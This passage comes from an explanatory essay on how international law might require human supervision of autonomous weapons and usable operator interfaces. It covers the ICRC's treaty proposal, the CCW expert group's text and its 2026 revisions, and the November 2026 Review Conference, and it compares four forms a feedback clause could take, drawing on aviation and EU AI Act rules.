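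In practice, an army might be able to keep both the drone's accuracy and a human role by letting the drone propose each attack and giving an operator only the power to refuse. She could not make it hit a civilian it would have spared, so the number of civilians it wrongly hit would probably stay at 10 or fall. The drawbacks would be delay, a radio link that the enemy could jam, and some wrongly refused attacks, which might leave a rocket launcher free to kill people elsewhere. Delay matters most for weapons like the frigate's gun, but that gun mainly shoots at missiles, which have nobody aboard. The dignity argument is most relevant to autonomous weapons that target people directly, which the ICRC wants to ban.

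## Proposals to write human-machine interaction into law

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is part of a longer list of treaty rules. The rest of the list would permit weapons like the frigate's gun on certain conditions, including some about what a person must be able to do while the weapon is running. The CCW's expert group spent three years on a text that covers much of the same material. It includes more on interfaces and training than the ICRC's list does, but mostly as recommendations.

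### The ICRC's treaty and the expert group's text

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and any autonomous weapon whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The user would need only "a reasonable degree of certainty" about the effects. Other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also limit how long each weapon operates, over what area, and how many times it may strike. States would have to ensure, "to the maximum extent feasible", that a person can supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and deactivate it where appropriate.

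Most of these rules limit what could happen after activation, so that a commander can judge all the possibilities beforehand. Only the last rule concerns interaction during the attack. It would require little that armed forces don't already do, since according to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, mines being the obvious exception.

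The Dutch chair of the GGE on LAWS revised the group's draft, known as the "rolling text", between sessions. The table compares the ICRC's list with the version the group provisionally agreed in December 2025.

| Subject | ICRC's recommended treaty | Expert group's text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing effects | Ban weapons that users cannot understand, predict and explain | Ban use if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" |
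| Judgement and control | No general clause, but limits on targets, time, area and number of strikes | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for compliance; states "should" ensure it through similar limits |
| Supervision | Required as far as feasible | No express clause |
| Stopping the weapon | A person must be able to intervene and deactivate it as far as feasible; otherwise it must destroy or neutralise itself | States "should" ensure timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or a similar mechanism |
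| Interfaces | No separate clause | States "should provide" understandable ones |
| Training | No separate clause | States "should" train operators and their chain of command in the weapon's capabilities and limitations |
| Automation bias | No separate clause | States "should" prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible" |

The words "and/or" make a practical difference. Suppose a navy can choose between a loitering munition with a radio link and one with only a timer. Under the ICRC's rule, the navy could choose the timer only if the radio link was not feasible. Under the December text, the navy could choose the timer because it was cheaper.

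The ICRC's list does not explicitly set requirements for interfaces, so they have to be inferred from the duty to enable effective supervision. Nobody can supervise a weapon effectively through an unreadable display, so that duty should include providing a readable one. But the ICRC wants a treaty partly because states draw different conclusions from general rules, and they could do the same with this clause because it is also general.

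The December text mentions interfaces directly, but only as a way to promote responsibility and accountability and to "mitigate the risk of unintended engagements". The United States described the issue in similar terms in 2018. Testing, training and measures against automation bias appear in a separate list of what states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". Read literally, that phrase means that the law does not already require them. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group, Stop Killer Robots asked states to delete the phrase. But the phrase is a poor guide to existing law, because the same list includes legal reviews of weapons, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires of its parties.

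Neither text would regulate the program that scored the warehouse, because both cover only autonomous weapons.

### What changed before adoption

By July 2026 the draft had become stronger. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The December version mentions none of these. The ICRC urged states to keep these words. It also asked them to restore a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, because other targets can become civilian again before the weapon strikes. An operator whose weapon attacks only warships does not need to watch for this change, so limiting targets can partly replace feedback.

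Under the December draft, states were to ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limitations "are understood". On 3 September the chair circulated a revision that changed this to "can be understood". The chair explained to the group that "an understanding is difficult to ensure", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript made by speech recognition.

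The new wording moves the requirement from people to the equipment and its documentation. A state could satisfy it with a well-explained weapon whose operators had never read the manual, though the state would then neglect the separate recommendation on training. The chair's reason is still fair, because a state can test before a war whether trained people can understand a system, but it can't guarantee what every operator will understand when using it.

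The heaviest cuts came on 4 September, the last day. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report, relays a *Washington Post* investigation that cited documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. According to the *Post*, American and Russian diplomats secured the deletion of requirements that systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users take ethics into account, and that people review AI-identified targets before a strike. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

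Austria partly corroborated this a week later. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and fundamental changes that "a few delegations" had introduced at the last minute, but did not name those delegations.

According to the *Washington Post*, several provisions of the Pentagon's own 2023 directive resemble the deleted clauses. The means-only view allows for that difference.

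The clause on judgement and control stayed in the text, reordered as "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier order but accepted the new one because, its delegate said in a UN transcript, the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. If Greece read it correctly, control by software alone could not satisfy the clause, though human control exercised early still could. In another UN transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The frigate's captain exercises human control when she decides to activate the gun, even if nobody could stop the shot that follows.

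The ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects also seems to have survived, because Türkiye that day listed the paragraph containing it among those worded as obligations. The loss of "predictable" therefore matters less. A user cannot anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon, so the ban still implies much of the lost requirement. But the text no longer includes an explicit requirement that a test engineer could work from.

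### The Review Conference of November 2026

The adopted report was not binding. It recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, which meets about every five years, endorse the group's text and decide by consensus what the group should do next. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the group's proposed task shrank, and quotes the successive drafts.

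| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing IHL, and develop further rules "where appropriate" |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Outcome | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

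Jurist reports that the final document gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop the instrument. Only after that will states decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Because the CCW works by consensus, any of its 128 parties can block a binding protocol.

The Friday draft came close to addressing the legal dispute over human-machine interaction. To "codify" a rule is to write down one that already exists, which is what supporters of the implied-requirement view want for understanding and supervision, while to develop further rules is to add to the law. A mandate with both words would have obliged the group to discuss which of its clauses were existing law and which were new. The final mandate contains neither word, so the group can draft a clause on interfaces without deciding whether it changes the law.

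A group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 governments in September that accepted the group's text as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. During the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published a higher figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument, which is a weaker commitment than the title suggests.

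The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections, argued that IHL already governs these weapons, and rejected the word "negotiate". Løvold reports corridor talk that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. In September Russia had told the preparatory meeting that human control is "an important element" in ensuring compliance with IHL, but that states should choose its "specific forms and methods" themselves, a position close to the means-only view. Türkiye had said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. China was less definite, asking for a "mutually acceptable mandate" and supporting the development of rules within the CCW.

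The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The result was a small step forward, because the group's previous task was to formulate "elements of an instrument" and it must now elaborate the instrument itself. But both mandates left the instrument's legal force open and required consensus, and the states that cut the text in September can do so again. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate in another forum, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. They might then get stronger rules on supervision and interfaces, but the United States and Russia would be free to ignore them.

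For decision-support systems, the main multilateral text remains the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It expressly covers software that helps people make military decisions. Endorsing states should provide training, test systems throughout their life cycle, and be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for example by deactivating the system. These commitments are political, and the November conference did not make them legally binding. The Declaration also has no clause specifically on interfaces, so a state could follow it while the analyst's screen displayed "95% accurate".

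### Four ways to draft a rule on feedback

If the group tries to write a binding clause on human-machine interaction, it will have to choose what the clause regulates. It could prescribe a result, the performance of people and equipment together, the equipment's features, or the steps a state must take before using the equipment. Here is one possible clause of each kind on operator feedback.

| Form | Sample clause |
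|---|---|
| Required outcome | The operator shall know at all times of any change in circumstances that requires the attack to stop. |
| Performance standard | The interface shall enable trained operators, in the conditions expected in use, to notice a change that requires the attack to stop while they can still stop it. |
| Technical specification | The display shall show the age of the target data, in figures at least five millimetres high, beside the control that stops the attack. |
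| Required testing process | Before fielding a system, and after each material change to it, a state shall test whether representative operators notice planted changes that require an attack to stop. It shall record the results and its reasons for accepting them. |

The outcome clause is the simplest and the least fair. A state would breach it whenever an operator missed something, even if the display was excellent and the operator had trained for months, or if nobody could have known about the change. Most of the law of attack requires care rather than a particular result, and few governments would accept an exception for displays.

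The specification has the opposite fault, because an army can comply with it exactly and still have useless feedback. For example, the age of the data might appear among thirty other numbers that nobody reads.

The performance standard rightly addresses whether the people using the system will notice such changes. But "enable" is vague, and a precise threshold can take many trials to verify. To show with 95% confidence that operators notice at least 99% of such changes, testers would need to plant 299 changes and see no misses, compared with about 30 for a 90% threshold. Negotiators who wrote a figure into the treaty would also be agreeing publicly on how many missed warnings they could tolerate.

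Under the testing clause alone, a state could find that its operators missed 40 out of 100 changes, record wartime urgency as its justification, and field the system anyway. The clause would still ensure that someone in the government knew the miss rate. Combining it with the performance standard would fix the worst fault of each, since the standard would define acceptable performance and the test would provide evidence of whether operators met it.

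### Cockpits and the EU AI Act

Regulators already use such a combination for airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration adopted rule 25.1302 in 2013 for equipment that flight crews use in large aeroplanes. A manufacturer must show that trained crews can safely perform every task associated with the equipment's intended function. Information and controls must be "clear and unambiguous" and usable in a way that suits the urgency, frequency and duration of the task. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help the crew manage errors they can reasonably be expected to make.

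The European Union's aviation agency had introduced an almost identical specification in 2007. The versions differ slightly in how they treat errors. The European one assumes a crew acting in good faith, while the American one lists exclusions such as malice and recklessness. Neither prescribes a font size or a type of screen. The agencies describe acceptable ways to show compliance in separate guidance, which they can revise more easily than the rule.

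A rule of this kind would probably have exposed two problems on the USS Vincennes that a requirement for "understandable" interfaces could have missed. First, anyone testing whether information suits the urgency of the task would have had to ask how a captain fighting gunboats was supposed to learn the airliner's altitude. The second problem was forgetting to move the identification receiver's range setting, an error that designers can expect.

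Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers systems that are closer to targeting software. Providers must design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can effectively oversee them, including through "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard it, and stop the system with a button or similar procedure. If a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, for example in policing.

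The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. One reason, according to its preamble, is that international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The Act therefore requires no equivalent of the two-person check when an analyst decides whether a man is a fighter, though the consequences of a false match are much worse.

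These laws show that legislators can regulate interfaces directly without prescribing every screen. They are weaker evidence that such rules would work in war. An airliner's manufacturer needs a certificate from a regulator that can refuse it, whereas a state reviews its own weapons. Pilots can die when a cockpit display misleads them, so they and their employers have a strong reason to want a good one. That incentive is weaker for targeting displays, because their errors usually kill someone other than the operator.

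Cockpit designers also don't have to plan for an enemy who studies the display's weaknesses. Regulators largely agree on what a safe landing is, whereas lawyers can disagree about whether an attack was proportionate even when they know all the facts. The aviation model is therefore better suited to feedback on the system's own state, such as whether the video is live, than to feedback on civilian harm. Article 14's obligations for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay them. There is too little experience of enforcement to know whether Article 14 improves decisions.

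### Obsolescence and variety

The United States has warned that technology will outrun codified standards, and this is true of the specification. A clause on the size of figures would be pointless for an operator who hears warnings through a headset. States can put such details in an annex that is easier to change. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention used such an annex in 2019 to add Novichok nerve agents to the convention's lists without a full treaty amendment. This approach would be less dependable in the CCW, where decisions customarily require consensus.

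The warning applies much less to the performance standard. Operators will need to notice changes in time whatever equipment they use. The 1907 phrase about ceasing to control a mine similarly still makes sense. New technology might make the standard harder to meet, but that would be a reason to test the technology rather than drop the standard.

A testing duty applies again after each material change, so it keeps up with technology. But if engineers retrain a target-recognition program every week, repeating a test with 299 planted changes each time would take up much of the operators' time. Governments would be tempted to call most updates immaterial, so the treaty would need to define "material" by something measurable, such as a change in the kinds of error the program makes.

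Variety among weapons is a harder problem than age. The performance clause requires operators to notice a change while they can still stop the attack, but no display could meet that standard for a system that has less than a second to protect a tank from a rocket. Drafters could exempt such systems, but it would be better to apply the clause to the decision to leave them switched on, as with the duty to cancel.

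The ICRC's "maximum extent feasible" and the EU's requirement that oversight be commensurate with risk, autonomy and context both let one clause cover situations as different as a naval gun and a drone over a town. They can also excuse almost anything unless somebody has to justify the lower standard, which is a good reason to require a written record of the test.

### Weapons that would spare civilians

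Suppose an army has to destroy a rocket launcher at the edge of a village. Its planners expect one civilian death if they use a loitering munition with a small warhead and no radio link, and four if they shell the position. A treaty that required live feedback from every autonomous weapon would prohibit the munition but not the shells, so the army might choose the shells. This is the most persuasive form of the American objection, because the rule itself would cause the harm.

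To deal with this case, States could make an exception for a weapon that fails the feedback standard if they expect it to cause less civilian harm than any feasible alternative. The comparison would have to include linked munitions that the government could reasonably have bought. Otherwise a government could qualify for the exception by buying only the cheaper munitions without a link. Even then, commanders would make the comparison under pressure and with estimates that favoured the weapon they already had, so the exception might become normal practice.

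The testing clause avoids the difficulty because it does not prohibit any weapon that a state has tested. The difficulty is greatest for the outcome clause, which would prohibit any autonomous weapon that cannot report back, even one used over open sea where nothing is likely to change.

### Checking compliance

Outsiders could check the specification most easily, by measuring the figures on a screen. But they would learn little from this, and the owner could change the software as soon as they left. Testing the performance standard would require the system, trained operators and realistic scenarios. Few armed forces would allow such tests, because they would show a rival how to overload their crews.

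Compliance with the mine rules is easier to check, at least after a war, because clearance teams can count the mines that failed to destroy themselves. A missed warning leaves a trace only in the state's own logs.

Requiring that compliance be verifiable is a demanding test for this part of the law. States have found a duty to verify targets worthwhile even though no inspector watches commanders decide which footage to open. A rule on feedback could work in the same imperfect way, through orders, training and military discipline. It could also work through purchasing, because an official who has to attach test results to a contract can refuse to pay for a display that failed. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a 2026 briefing on military procurement whose organisers describe procurement as the phase at which "human-machine interaction requirements are specified".

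Test records would be most useful after something went wrong. Under the December text, states "must" ensure effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may involve violations, which is stronger language than the text uses for interfaces. Earlier test results could help an investigator tell whether most operators notice the warning that this operator missed. If they do, the inquiry should look at the operator. If most of them miss it too, the inquiry should look at whoever accepted the system.

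### What a new rule would imply about the old ones

An earlier version of the expert group's text said that states "shall" refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. On 3 September the chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that using "should" instead "risks watering down existing obligations". The chair deleted the paragraph.

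The same risk applies to interfaces. Suppose a treaty says that states "should" supply understandable displays, and an army then bombs a school because its display did not show how old the data was. Its government could argue that states had considered displays and chosen to make them optional. The duty to verify the target is separate and would still apply, but this would be harder to argue than it was before the treaty.

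The ICRC says new limits would be "additional and complementary" to existing IHL and would not displace it. A treaty could include a clause to that effect, which would protect the duty to verify. The clause would leave open whether that duty already requires a readable display, and governments that disagree about this might sign the treaty for that reason.

The form of the rule also matters, because a specification can be read to mean that anything it does not list is optional. A performance standard is safer if it begins with the existing duty, as in "To do everything feasible to verify targets, states shall ensure that interfaces enable trained operators to notice...". A government that accepted this wording could hardly argue later that displays have nothing to do with verification.

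Leaving the law unwritten does not avoid the problem either. Since September 2026, a government has been able to argue that states discussed requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable and decided against it. The argument is weak, because the text was never binding and its ban on unforeseeable effects seems to have survived, but a government accused of using an unpredictable weapon may well make it.
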